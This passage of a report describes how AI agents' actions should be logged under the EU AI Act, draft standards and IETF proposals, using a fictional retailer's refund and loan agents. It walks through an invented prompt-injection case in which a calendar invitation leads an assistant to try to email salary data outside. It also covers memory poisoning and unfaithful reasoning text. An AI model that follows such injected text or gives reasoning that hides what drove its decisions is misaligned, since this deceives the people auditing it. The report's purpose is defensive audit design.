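ISO/IEC 24970 applies to AI systems anywhere and is not tied to one law. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing a companion standard for the AI Act. CEN opened the draft, prEN 18229-1, for comments from national members on 28 May 2026. Smith says the two standards divide the work deliberately, with the international one supplying the technical foundation and the European one connecting it to the law. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as part of its own requirements.

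CEN is clearer than Article 12 about how much traceability is enough. Under its definition, the logs must allow a competent authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention the deployer or a rejected loan applicant, so a log could meet it and still be useless to someone who wants to contest a refusal.

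The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which is useful for agents. If the loan agent must wait for a credit officer's approval for amounts above 1,000 euros and the approval never arrives, the missing approval is an event. A system can log it only if the approval requirement is encoded in the harness.

CEN then groups events by the purposes in Article 12. The loan agent examples are again illustrations.

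| Purpose in Article 12 | Group in the May 2026 draft | Possible event for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Events for analysing hazardous situations, in two groups | Applicants from one district are refused far more often than before |
| Identifying substantial modifications | Events that indicate a potential substantial modification | The retailer begins to use the scores to screen job applicants |
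| Post-market monitoring | Events for post-market monitoring | More borrowers miss payments than the scores predicted |
| Monitoring by the deployer | Events that help the deployer monitor operation | A credit officer overrides five scores in one morning |
| Minimum for remote biometric identification | Separate requirements on period of use, database, input data and reviewers | None |

According to the draft's introduction, the clause on events links these groups to the objectives of logging and sets requirements for how to determine exactly which events to log. The provider works from its own analysis of hazardous situations, and a separate table ties some requirements to the characteristics of those situations, such as whether the harm is irreversible. Two providers of similar loan agents could therefore arrive at different lists of events and both follow the standard.

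The analysis may also cover less than a retailer expects, because CEN defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of these. The loan agent causes harm if it refuses people because of their ethnic origin. But if a fraudster tricks it into approving bad loans and the retailer loses 300,000 euros, the loss probably doesn't count as harm unless the fraud also affects someone's rights. The retailer would still want a log of the fraud, but would have to specify that log itself.

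CEN's general examples of events suit industrial equipment better than agents. They include a change in a temperature reading, a device that switches off, and changes in processor use, prediction accuracy, security status or data quality. A tool call isn't among them, though it would fit the broad definition of an event.

Under the draft, logs record events "according to pre-defined criteria", but one subclause is titled "Continual reassessment of events to log", which suggests that a provider can't plan all its logging in advance. The two are compatible if the provider sets its criteria before launch and revises them as it learns more. In the refund agent's case, staff would add mentions of lawyers to the criteria after three months. The log would then capture later emails that mention lawyers, but not the earlier ones that had revealed the problem.

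### What a finished standard would change

European standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one for the AI Act in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Annex ZA of CEN's draft lists the requirements that draft covers. Without a cited standard, the loan agent's provider has to show for itself that the events it chose to log serve all three purposes of Article 12.

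Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that the first standard the Commission cited under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. Following that standard gives no presumption of conformity with the logging requirements in Article 12.

The timetable for the logging standards is tight. CEN's catalogue lists publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about six months before their duties begin, and the Commission would still have to cite the European standard. The comment period on prEN 18229-1 was due to begin by February 2025 but started more than 15 months late. Another delay of that length would push publication well into 2028, after the loan agent's provider had to comply.

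### Guidance written for agents

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific list. Under its principle of auditability, developers should log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, its outputs and the outcomes. They should also log its reasoning: how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. For the loan agent, the parameters would include the identifier used to look up Anna Müller, which an investigator would need to find the mix-up.

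IMDA's framework for agents, also from Singapore, leaves more of the choice to each organisation. The texts also differ in legal force.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Who chooses what to log |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider, for three purposes; a fixed minimum for remote biometric identification |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft of a voluntary standard | The provider, according to risk and with a written justification |
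| prEN 18229-1 | Draft of a voluntary standard that could give a presumption of conformity | The provider, within groups of events |
| IMDA's framework | Voluntary guidance | Each organisation, from its own objectives |
| Companion report to the Singapore Consensus | Voluntary guidance | The report lists the contents; deployers adapt the logging to their setting |

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a common baseline of audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions, but the passages they quote don't fully support this. China's cybersecurity standards committee tells operators to keep logs of system and user activity. A Chinese emergency response centre recommends a complete log audit mechanism for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The OECD's principles connect traceability with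 inquiry into a system's outcomes. Article 12 requires automatic recording, but none of these passages mentions tampering. A Help Net Security article argues that logs open to silent alteration have no value as evidence, although its author is developing a tool that signs agents' log entries and so has an interest in the argument. The regulators seem to agree that logs should exist and be useful for review, but not on a shared specification.

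A software company that rents a model may also be unable to log every plan the model rejected, as the advice to log reasoning would require, because it may receive only a summary of that reasoning. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, Google's approach to secure agents includes intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible. Google also warns that logs can become a target because they contain users' inputs and sensitive tool parameters. A full record of the loan agent's work would contain every applicant's income and payment history.

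Some of the guidance also says users should be able to see the record. Bengio and colleagues want developers to build interfaces that let people inspect what an agent did on their behalf. They cite an OpenAI proposal for a ledger of actions that users can check afterwards instead of approving each step. The loan agent works for the retailer, so the retailer's staff would be able to see the ledger, but an applicant whose loan it refused would have to ask them about it.

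## Which events and fields belong in the record of an agent's run?

A retailer that follows the advice to log inputs, tool calls and outcomes must still decide when its harness writes an entry and what the entry contains. Researchers and engineers have proposed several lists of agent events to log. The lists are mostly similar, but they differ on whether an entry must name the person behind an action and whether a tool call's arguments should be readable in the log itself.

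### The events of a run

The table follows a run of the refund agent from the incoming email to the end. The events come from Pirch and colleagues' list of what an agent's software should log. The fields for each tool call are those that Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. The refund agent's details are illustrative.

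| Where it occurs | Event | What the entry should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Request received | The channel, the sender, a reference to the email, and whether the harness accepted it |
| Harness | Context assembled | References to the instructions, notes and documents that went in |
| Harness and model supplier | Model called | The time, the model version and the supplier's request number |
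| Harness | Tool call proposed | The tool and arguments that the model returned |
| Harness | Permission checked | The rule, the limit in force and the result |
| Harness and staff | Approval asked and given | What the member of staff saw, who answered, when, and what they approved |
| Tool | Tool run | The account used and the arguments the tool received |
| Harness | Result returned | A confirmation number, an error or a timeout |
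| Memory store | Memory written | The new text, the text it replaced and its source |
| Link to another agent | Task handed over | The receiving agent, the task, the authority passed on and its expiry |
| Harness | Run ended | Whether the agent finished, a person stopped it, it reached its step limit or it crashed |

The log needs separate entries for the tool call the model proposes and the call that actually runs, because the harness may block or change the proposed call. Suppose the payment service refunds 1,480 euros for a 148-euro grinder. If the log records only the payment, nobody can tell whether the model's call contained the wrong amount or the harness misplaced a decimal point.

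Memory entries are easy to overlook when deciding what to log, because writing a note harms nobody at the time. Surapani and colleagues warn that untrusted text can enter an agent's memory in one run and reappear in a later one as if it were trustworthy. For example, a customer might write that the retailer has agreed to refund all her orders without a return. If the agent saves this as a note and acts on it a month later, the second run appears to follow the retailer's own records. An investigator needs the log record of the saved note to see that it came from the customer.

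A run can also end without a final entry, for instance when the server loses power. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format, Sharif (2026) calls such a run orphaned and recommends that a monitoring system detect it and write the missing entry, marked as a failure. Otherwise an auditor can't distinguish a crashed run from one that is still going.

Some relevant events happen between runs. Pirch and colleagues include the installation of new skills, and Sharif includes configuration changes and key replacements. If an auditor finds a 300-euro refund without approval, the harness may have broken the rule, or somebody may have raised the limit for unapproved refunds that morning. The auditor can tell which happened only if the log includes changes to the limit.

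### The entries for one refund

The grinder run involves three model calls and three tool calls, counting the reply to the customer. If every event gets its own entry, the run leaves about 20. Entries 10 to 13 cover the refund, and they share these values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | run-5521 |
| Agent | refund-agent, version 3.2 |
| Requested by | Customer 20817, by email |
| Acting for | The retailer |
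| Authority | Grant 14: refunds up to 200 euros, given by the head of customer service, valid 1 September to 31 December 2026 |
| Account | The refund agent's own account at the payment service |
| Tool | The payment service's refund function |
| Arguments | Order 88431; 148.00 euros; to the original card |

The remaining fields change from entry to entry:

| Entry | Parent | Time on 5 October 2026 (UTC) | Event | Outcome |
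|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 09:14:07.300 | Tool call proposed | Passed to the permission check |
| 11 | 10 | 09:14:07.310 | Permission checked | Allowed: 148 is below 200 |
| 12 | 11 | 09:14:07.320 | Tool run | Request sent |
| 13 | 12 | 09:14:08.210 | Result returned | Paid, confirmation R-90277 |

The agent answers many emails at once, so entries from different runs mix in the log. The run number shows which run each entry belongs to. The parent number shows which earlier entry led to it, so a reviewer can trace the payment back to the model call in entry 9 and then to the email.

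"Requested by" and "acting for" are separate fields because the customer asked for the refund but had no power to grant it. A single "user" field would be enough in simpler cases, such as a personal assistant that books a meeting for its owner, where one person fills both roles. In the refund agent's log, a single field would either leave out the customer or suggest that she approved her own refund.

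The authority field records the account under which the payment service accepted the agent, and the grant that defines what the retailer allowed the agent to do with that account. With the grant's dates and limit in the log, an auditor can check an October refund against the rule in force at the time, even if the retailer has since changed it.

At 248 euros, the harness would have added two entries between 11 and 12, one for the approval request and one for the answer. Surapani and colleagues argue that an approver who sees only "allow this action?" doesn't know what authority they are lending. They would show the operation, its arguments, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the agent's authority. The retailer should log that display. If the member of staff approved 248 euros and the payment service paid 284, the entries for the approval and the tool run will show different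 amounts.

The harness should write an entry both before it sends the payment request and after the payment service answers. If it writes only afterwards and crashes after sending the request, 148 euros leave the account with no entry. A later entry is also weaker evidence because, as Sharif points out, it can't prove that a check took place before the payment. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, his format requires an entry before the agent moves money, changes outside data or hands over a task. The same reasoning applies to the refund agent.

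In Sharif's own example, an agent runs a sanctions check and then transfers 500 pounds. The entry for the check is labelled "pre_execution", meaning that the software wrote it before the call. But the entry also gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the call ended. An investigator shouldn't rely on such a label alone, and can compare the entry's time with the time in the payment service's ledger.

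### Refused and failed actions

A log that records only completed actions can make an attack look like routine work. Surapani and colleagues work through an invented case in which an employee asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking the assistant to send her salary information to an outside address. The assistant reads the calendar, then tries to look up her salary and email the outside address. A check outside the model refuses both calls because the employee had authorised the assistant only to read her calendar. If the log omitted the refused calls, it would contain only a harmless calendar lookup, with no evidence that the model had followed the attacker's instruction or that the check had stopped the attack.

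Refusals can also reveal a bad rule. If the harness refuses every refund to customers who paid in Swiss francs, staff need to see those refusals to correct the rule. The entry must give a reason, because "denied" alone could mean either an attack or a misconfigured currency. Sharif lists nine reason codes, including a missing permission, a revoked agent and a repeated request. None covers an amount above a limit, so the retailer would have to add its own code, which the format permits.

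The record needs to distinguish a timeout from an ordinary failure, and Sharif has a separate outcome for each. When the payment service doesn't answer within ten seconds, the refund may or may not have gone through. A harness that treats this as an ordinary failure and tries again could pay the customer twice. An investigator who finds a timeout followed by a second refund call knows to check the ledger for two payments.

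The refusals a log can contain depend on where the check runs. In the calendar case, a check next to the model can inspect the proposed email but not a call that a second agent makes by another route. A check at the email service covers every message, but it receives only a valid credential and an outside address, so it can't distinguish this email from one the employee wanted to send. The harness can connect the email to the invitation if it records where each piece of text came from. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position is enough. For the retailer, this means collecting refusals from both the payment service and its own harness.

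### How an action leads back to a person's grant

The refund entries lead to the head of customer service in one step, because one agent acts under one grant. The path gets longer when agents hand tasks to each other. Suppose the refund agent asks an agent at the courier company to check the delivery photos of the grinder and file a damage claim. The courier's claims system receives the claim from the courier's own agent, so someone has to trace it back through two companies to find out who authorised it.

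Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to do this in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Applied to the grinder, it would work like this:

1. The head of customer service allows the refund agent to have damage claims filed. An entry records the old permissions, the new ones and her identity.
2. The customer's email opens a run. The harness gives the run a trace identifier, which stays the same for all the work that follows.
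3. The refund agent hands over the task. An entry names both agents, the narrower authority that goes with the task (one parcel, one claim, up to 148 euros) and the time when this authority expires.
4. The harness sends the trace identifier, the number of the handover entry and the chain of people and agents so far along with the request. They can travel in the header of the web request or inside the access token that proves the agent's permission.
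5. The courier's agent adds itself to the end of the chain. It must not remove or reorder the earlier names.
6. The claims system logs the claim with the trace identifier and the whole chain.

An investigator with access to both companies' logs can then search for the trace identifier and read the chain backwards. The entries from steps 1 and 3 also show which permissions were in force at any moment, so a later policy change doesn't mislead the investigator.

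These links matter most when a task that spans several companies goes wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. She needs linked records to tell which of the three agents made the mistake and whom to ask for a refund.

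The chain breaks if any participant fails to pass on the identifiers. If the courier's agent omits them, the claims system still receives a request from a valid account that passes every check, but the claim can be traced back only as far as the courier's agent. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls with no valid credentials because the calls look legitimate. In the sources they reviewed, they found no documented system in which agents delegate tasks across companies, so nobody has yet shown that the chain stays complete between companies in practice.

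PROV-DM, published in 2013 by the web standards body W3C, is a standard vocabulary for such links. Its relation "acted on behalf of" could describe each step from the courier's agent to the head of customer service. But according to Surapani and colleagues, PROV-DM doesn't protect records from tampering or match up records from different organisations.

A complete chain would also reveal to the courier who at the retailer took part in the case and roughly how many steps it involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at the company boundary. The courier would then need the retailer's help to identify the person behind a claim.

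Even an unbroken chain shows only who passed authority to whom. The head of customer service granted refunds of up to 200 euros. If the agent sees a lawyer mentioned in the email and therefore refunds a parcel that did arrive, it stays within that grant, though she never meant to allow such refunds. Surapani and colleagues argue that better cryptography can't solve this problem. The retailer would have to ask a person to approve consequential actions, or prove formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

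### What a shared account hides

Many programs call other services through a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose the refund agent, a nightly accounting program and three clerks all share a service account called "retail-payments", so every entry in the payment service's ledger is recorded under that name.

When the agent shares an account with clerks, its log is harder to check against the ledger. If a refund appears only in the ledger, the agent's log may be incomplete, or a clerk may have made the payment. The shared account also needs enough permissions for everyone who uses it, so the payment service may accept a call that exceeds the agent's own grant. And if the agent misbehaves, the retailer can't block the account without also stopping the clerks.

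Giving each agent its own account solves these problems but doesn't identify a person. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the official documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents. Each agent runs under a service role, a set of permissions that the platform assigns to software. Amazon's audit log can attribute every call to that role, but the role doesn't identify the person the agent is acting for. When one agent calls another, the second runs under permissions the role already has, not a narrower set granted for the task. The review describes the same pattern at Google and Microsoft.

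The retailer can fill part of this gap itself. Its harness has the email that opened the run and the grant that applies, and it can put the run number in the payment's reference field. The ledger then points to the right run even though the payment service has no information about the customer or the head of customer service.

It is unclear how many organisations can trace actions this far. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28 per cent of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. The figure doesn't support that inference, because a company that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would not be counted in the 28 per cent.

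### The formats on offer

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues made an early case for activity logs, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. Proposals have since become detailed enough to compare field by field. But as of August 2026, Surapani and colleagues found no standard, or combination of standards, that covers everything from an agent's identity to its audit trail.

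OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share. Its conventions for generative AI suit developers better than auditors. In the 2025 versions, which the project still labelled as in development, the standard fields included the type of operation, the model and tool names, the amount of text processed and any error. Prompts, answers, and the tool's arguments and results were recorded only if an operator opted in. With the defaults, the record of the grinder run would show that the refund tool ran for 0.9 seconds, but not the 148 euros or the order number.

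The other two formats are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless the author updates it. The IETF's tracker lists both Sharif's first version, from March 2026, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft as individual submissions, so neither has formal standing as a standard. Sharif marks his draft "Standards Track", but this only indicates the status he hopes it will reach.

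**Agent Audit Trail**, in Sharif's version of 19 August, has 12 mandatory fields:

- the entry's number, the time, the run and the previous entry;
- the agent's identifier and software version;
- the type of action, its details and the outcome;
- whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action;
- a "trust level", which says how thoroughly the agent has proved its identity;
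- a hash of the previous entry, which helps to reveal tampering.

The timing field is new since March. The trust levels come from another of Sharif's drafts, so anyone who adopts this format also adopts part of that draft. None of the 12 fields names the customer, the retailer or the head of customer service. The format has an entry type for passing a decision to a human and an optional field for cases where a human intervened, but it has no entry type for a person's approval, so a plain "yes" to a 248-euro refund has no obvious place.

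Sharif also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect personal data. A tool call's arguments appear only as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from them. An auditor can check the original arguments against the hash but can't read them from it. Companies that need the arguments must keep them in a separate system, linked to the log by entry number. In the 500-pound example, the amount is readable only because it also appears in an optional field for estimated cost, and the recipient isn't readable anywhere in the log. The auditor who wants to list all refunds above 200 euros therefore depends on a second store whose contents the format doesn't define.

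The draft is also an unreliable guide to the AI Act. The August version still says that the high-risk logging duties took effect that month, although the Digital Omnibus had already postponed them. Its checklist also applies the minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification to high-risk systems in general. Article 12 requires a record of which database a face search used, but Sharif substitutes the agent's identifier and version.

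**Agent Auditing Architecture**, Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft of 7 September, describes three layers. In the first, each participant writes its own records: the user's side records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and handovers, and outside services record what they did. In the second, participants pass the trace identifier and the chain along with each request. The third is optional and adds outside evidence that a record existed and where it came from.

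The draft's main strength is recording who acted and on whose authority, which is the weakest part of Sharif's draft. Its sample entry for an action names the agent, the person it acts for, the whole chain and the permission in force, but omits the action's arguments and outcome. It shows that an agent asked a calendar service to create an event, but not which event or whether the request succeeded. Kühlewind and Birkholz call these field names placeholders and leave the final data format and the relationship to OpenTelemetry to future work. They also acknowledge that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

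| Format | Standing in autumn 2026 | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions (2025 versions) | Open-source conventions, then in development | Timing, model and tool names, errors | Text, arguments and results, unless the operator switches them on |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft; expires 19 February 2027 | Outcomes, reasons for refusals, entries before the action | The person represented; readable arguments; a clear place for approvals |
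| Agent Auditing Architecture | Individual draft; expires 11 March 2027 | The person represented, the chain and changes of permission | A finished format; arguments and outcomes in its sample entry |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Commercial service | Every call linked to a service role | The person represented |

A retailer that wants the refund record today has to assemble it from several of these. It could take the outcomes and the timing field from Sharif, take the person represented and the chain from Kühlewind and Birkholz, and add its own fields for the grant and the approver. It would also need to keep the arguments readable for the auditor, in a store that few people can open. If the IETF later settles on different field names, the retailer can rename its fields to match.

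## What must be recorded about a learned system beyond its configuration?

The retailer opens a second online shop and copies its refund agent there. Both agents have the same harness, instructions, tools and 200-euro limit, and call a model with the same name, so a scanner that compares their settings finds no difference. Yet the same email about a broken grinder leads to a refund in the first shop and a request for photos in the second. The log entries for the two runs show that the agents acted differently but don't show the reason.

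Two agents with the same configuration may behave differently for four reasons. The AI company may have changed the model without changing the model's name. The harness may have put different text into the context. One agent may have built up memory that the other lacks. The same model can also return different answers to the same input.

| Hidden difference | Record that would reveal it | Who can make that record |
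|---|---|---|
| The model changed behind its name | The exact model version, or a fingerprint of its weights | The model supplier, or a deployer that runs the model itself |
| The context differed | The full text sent at each step, or everything needed to rebuild it | Whoever runs the harness |
| Memory had accumulated | A snapshot of the memory and every later change to it | Whoever runs the harness |
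| The output varied by chance | The output itself, the sampling settings, and the serving software and hardware | The harness for the output; mostly the supplier for the rest |

### The model behind the name

A model's weights are its trained parameters, stored in files. A company that runs a model on its own machines can compute a hash of those files and log it with every run, since the hash changes if anyone changes the weights. The retailer rents its model and has no access to the files, so it can log only the model name it requested and the version the AI company reports.

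Many suppliers offer endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that are pinned to one version of a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked whether such endpoints stay the same. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each candidate token. Some suppliers return the highest of these probabilities with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and compared the probabilities over time. The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers averaged several requests and tested whether the difference between two periods was larger than chance would produce.

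The researchers checked 189 endpoints from 10 suppliers every hour for more than four months. The 14 endpoints at Fireworks had 9 likely changes in behaviour between them, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. The 71 at Chutes had 11, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. At these rates, a retailer that relied on one endpoint for a year should expect the model's behaviour to change once or twice, even if the retailer changed none of its own settings.

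The test also detects new hardware or serving software, the programs that run the model, so the count doesn't show how often suppliers swapped models. Chauvin and colleagues didn't try to separate these causes, since any of them can affect a customer's application. In trials on models they had altered themselves, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return the probabilities the method needs.

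Other tests compare a supplier's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary prompts with one answer to each, and cites studies that found commercial gateways making deceptive claims about which model they serve. It also cites work showing that the fingerprints some tests look for can be faked. A version number in the retailer's log is therefore the supplier's claim, and a periodic test gives the retailer some independent evidence.

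A supplier can also change an agent's behaviour by editing the instructions it adds to every request. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a hash of them would not reveal the edit. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on the social network X received a version with modified instructions. The developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

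### The context and the memory

The harness assembles the context, so whoever runs it can save the exact text of every model call. This is the most reliable record, but it takes a lot of storage because each context repeats most of the previous one. They can instead save references and rebuild the text later. For the grinder run, a reviewer would then need the email, the versions of the instructions and tool descriptions, the notes on the customer, the order data as it stood that morning, and the version of the harness that put them together.

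A reviewer can rebuild the context an agent was given only if someone kept the versions in use at the time. If someone edits the refund policy in place, a logged reference to "refund policy" will point to the current text instead of the text the agent used. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends managing prompts, document indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies as versioned assets, so that each change has a recorded author and time. The harness can also log a hash of the complete context. If the rebuilt text produces the same hash, the reviewer knows that nothing is missing.

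References are not enough in one common case, even if every document has a version. In long runs, some harnesses replace the earlier steps with a model-written summary. Later decisions depend on the summary's wording, and summarising the same steps again may produce different wording, so the harness has to save the summary itself.

Two copies of an agent that start out the same can come to behave differently because of what each has saved to memory. The first shop's agent may have saved a note that the courier breaks many parcels, so it now refunds broken grinders without asking for photos, while the second shop's agent has no such note. If the retailer has a snapshot of the memory from 1 October and an entry for every note written, changed or deleted since, it can work out what the memory contained on any later day.

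The log must also record which notes the harness put into the context of each run. Most harnesses with a large memory retrieve only a few notes at a time, so two agents with identical memories may retrieve different notes if customers phrase their emails differently.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

After the model has scored each candidate for the next token, the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature determines how much room it leaves for chance. For a token i with score z, at temperature T:

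`P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / [sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j]`

If the only candidates were "refund" with a score of 2 and "photo" with a score of 1, the software would pick "refund" 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero it always picks the candidate with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same answer.

In practice, running a model again with the same configuration and prompt often doesn't reproduce its output. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. Horace He and his colleagues sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992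 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 in "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from very many such additions.

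Serving software processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the order in which the processors add numbers depends partly on the size of the batch. Horace He found that the same batch gives the same result every time, although engineers had often blamed varying results on the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations. A customer can't control whose requests share its batch, so the refund agent's answer may depend on how busy the AI company's servers were at 09:14. ISO/IEC's draft logging standard mentions user load as a surrounding condition that a log can record, but the retailer can't observe it.

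Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions stayed the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds and an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds.

A rounding difference can change the output only when two candidate tokens have almost the same score. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers to 350 requests run one at a time with the answers to the same requests run under normal batching. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. Once one token differed, most answers quickly lost any resemblance to the original, because the model bases each new token on all the earlier ones.

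An agent has more opportunities to diverge, because one changed word can lead to a different tool call, which returns different data. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt each of 500 software tasks ten times under each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. Runs of the same task often split within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies. Success rates varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. With one model and harness, temperature zero cut the average success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent. A retailer that chose temperature zero to make its logs easier to reproduce could end up with a worse agent.

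Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to remove this variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the software split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With a Llama model, three of the four setups they tried matched in every comparison, but with a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, and the researchers were promoting their own program, which passed all the tests. Still, logging that such a mode was on doesn't establish that a run can be reproduced.

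Suppliers may also not offer these modes because they slow the server. When Gond and colleagues had a server handle 11 requests at once, only one of which needed reproducible output, its total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, so the other ten requests were slowed too. Their own method confines most of the extra work to the requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) reports speeds 15 to 324 per cent higher than those of software that fixes the order of additions for every batch size. If such methods spread, suppliers could more easily offer reproducible output to customers who need it for audits.

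### Recording a run and reproducing it

If the harness saves the model's output at every step, an investigator can find out what happened in a run without reproducing it. For example, the log can show that the model requested a refund of 148 euros, whether or not it would do so again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends saving the model's output and treating it as fixed. A developer can then rerun the harness's ordinary code with the saved outputs and tool results, which should be enough to find an error such as a misplaced decimal point in the harness.

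Calling the model again shows how it tends to respond to a given context. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a fair test needs the original context, tool results and sampling settings, and the investigator must also keep the agent's environment as it was in the original run. Otherwise, when an investigator tests an agent's decision to grant a refund, the order database will show that the customer has already been refunded, and the agent will refuse. The test must also not issue a second refund. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) solves this problem with ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request, so any variation comes from the model.

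Saved tool results help only while the new run makes the same calls. If the model requests the courier's delivery record, which it didn't request in the original run, there is no saved result to return. In an experiment in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), 52 of 56 repeated model calls no longer lined up with the original run, leaving about one comparable call per run.

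The same work shows that reproducing an answer can depend on who runs the model. The researchers sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, the number that starts the random draws, and none of 4 comparisons produced matching answers. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed. The researchers couldn't check because the service's responses didn't identify the system that produced them.

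Even on a company's own server, a replay is valid only within one fixed combination of hardware and software (*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, 2026). The record should therefore include the processor type, serving software version, number format, temperature and seed. The retailer can log the temperature and seed it sends, although *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some current models may not accept a temperature setting. The AI company would have to supply the rest.

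Because exact reproduction often fails, *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the repeated action matches the recorded one. For the grinder email, the retailer might write that the model requested the same refund in 46 of 50 reruns. This is more informative than "replay failed" because it shows that the original decision was typical.

Reruns can also test a suspected cause. To find out whether the word "lawyer" prompted a refund, the retailer could run the email 50 times as written and 50 times without that word. If the agent gives a refund 40 times with the word and 15 times without it, the word probably mattered. A result of 40 and 37 would be little evidence that it did. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* proposes first measuring how much the results differ when nothing is changed, and not reporting any effect smaller than that.

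### Reasoning text as evidence

Reading the agent's reasoning would be easier than running an email 100 times. A deployer that runs an open model itself can log the full reasoning. One that uses a supplier's model may get only a summary, as OpenAI's customers do, or nothing if the supplier or the harness doesn't pass the reasoning on. The log entry should state whether it contains the full reasoning, a summary or neither, because a summary can leave out the sentence an investigator needs.

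Even the full reasoning text does not record the calculation behind a decision. The model generates this text token by token, just as it generates the answer, and the text can omit something that changed the result. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes such unfaithful explanations. Ojewale and colleagues cite this paper and other work on the limits of studying large models from their behaviour, and conclude that organisations should document the process around the model.

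If the refund agent's reasoning text mentions the customer's lawyer, the investigator has a good lead. But the lawyer may have influenced the decision even if the text mentions only that the item was damaged and within the return period. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept the lack of any mention in the reasoning as evidence that a forbidden factor, such as a loan applicant's nationality, played no part. Comparing the agent's decisions with and without the factor gives stronger evidence, and it requires the saved context.

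Reasoning text is also an input, and Bjarnason and colleagues count it as part of an agent's run because later steps build on it. If a supplier hides the reasoning but carries it from one model call to the next, the retailer's copy of the context is incomplete. Replacing the missing reasoning with a summary would give the model a different input.

### Evaluation results and drift

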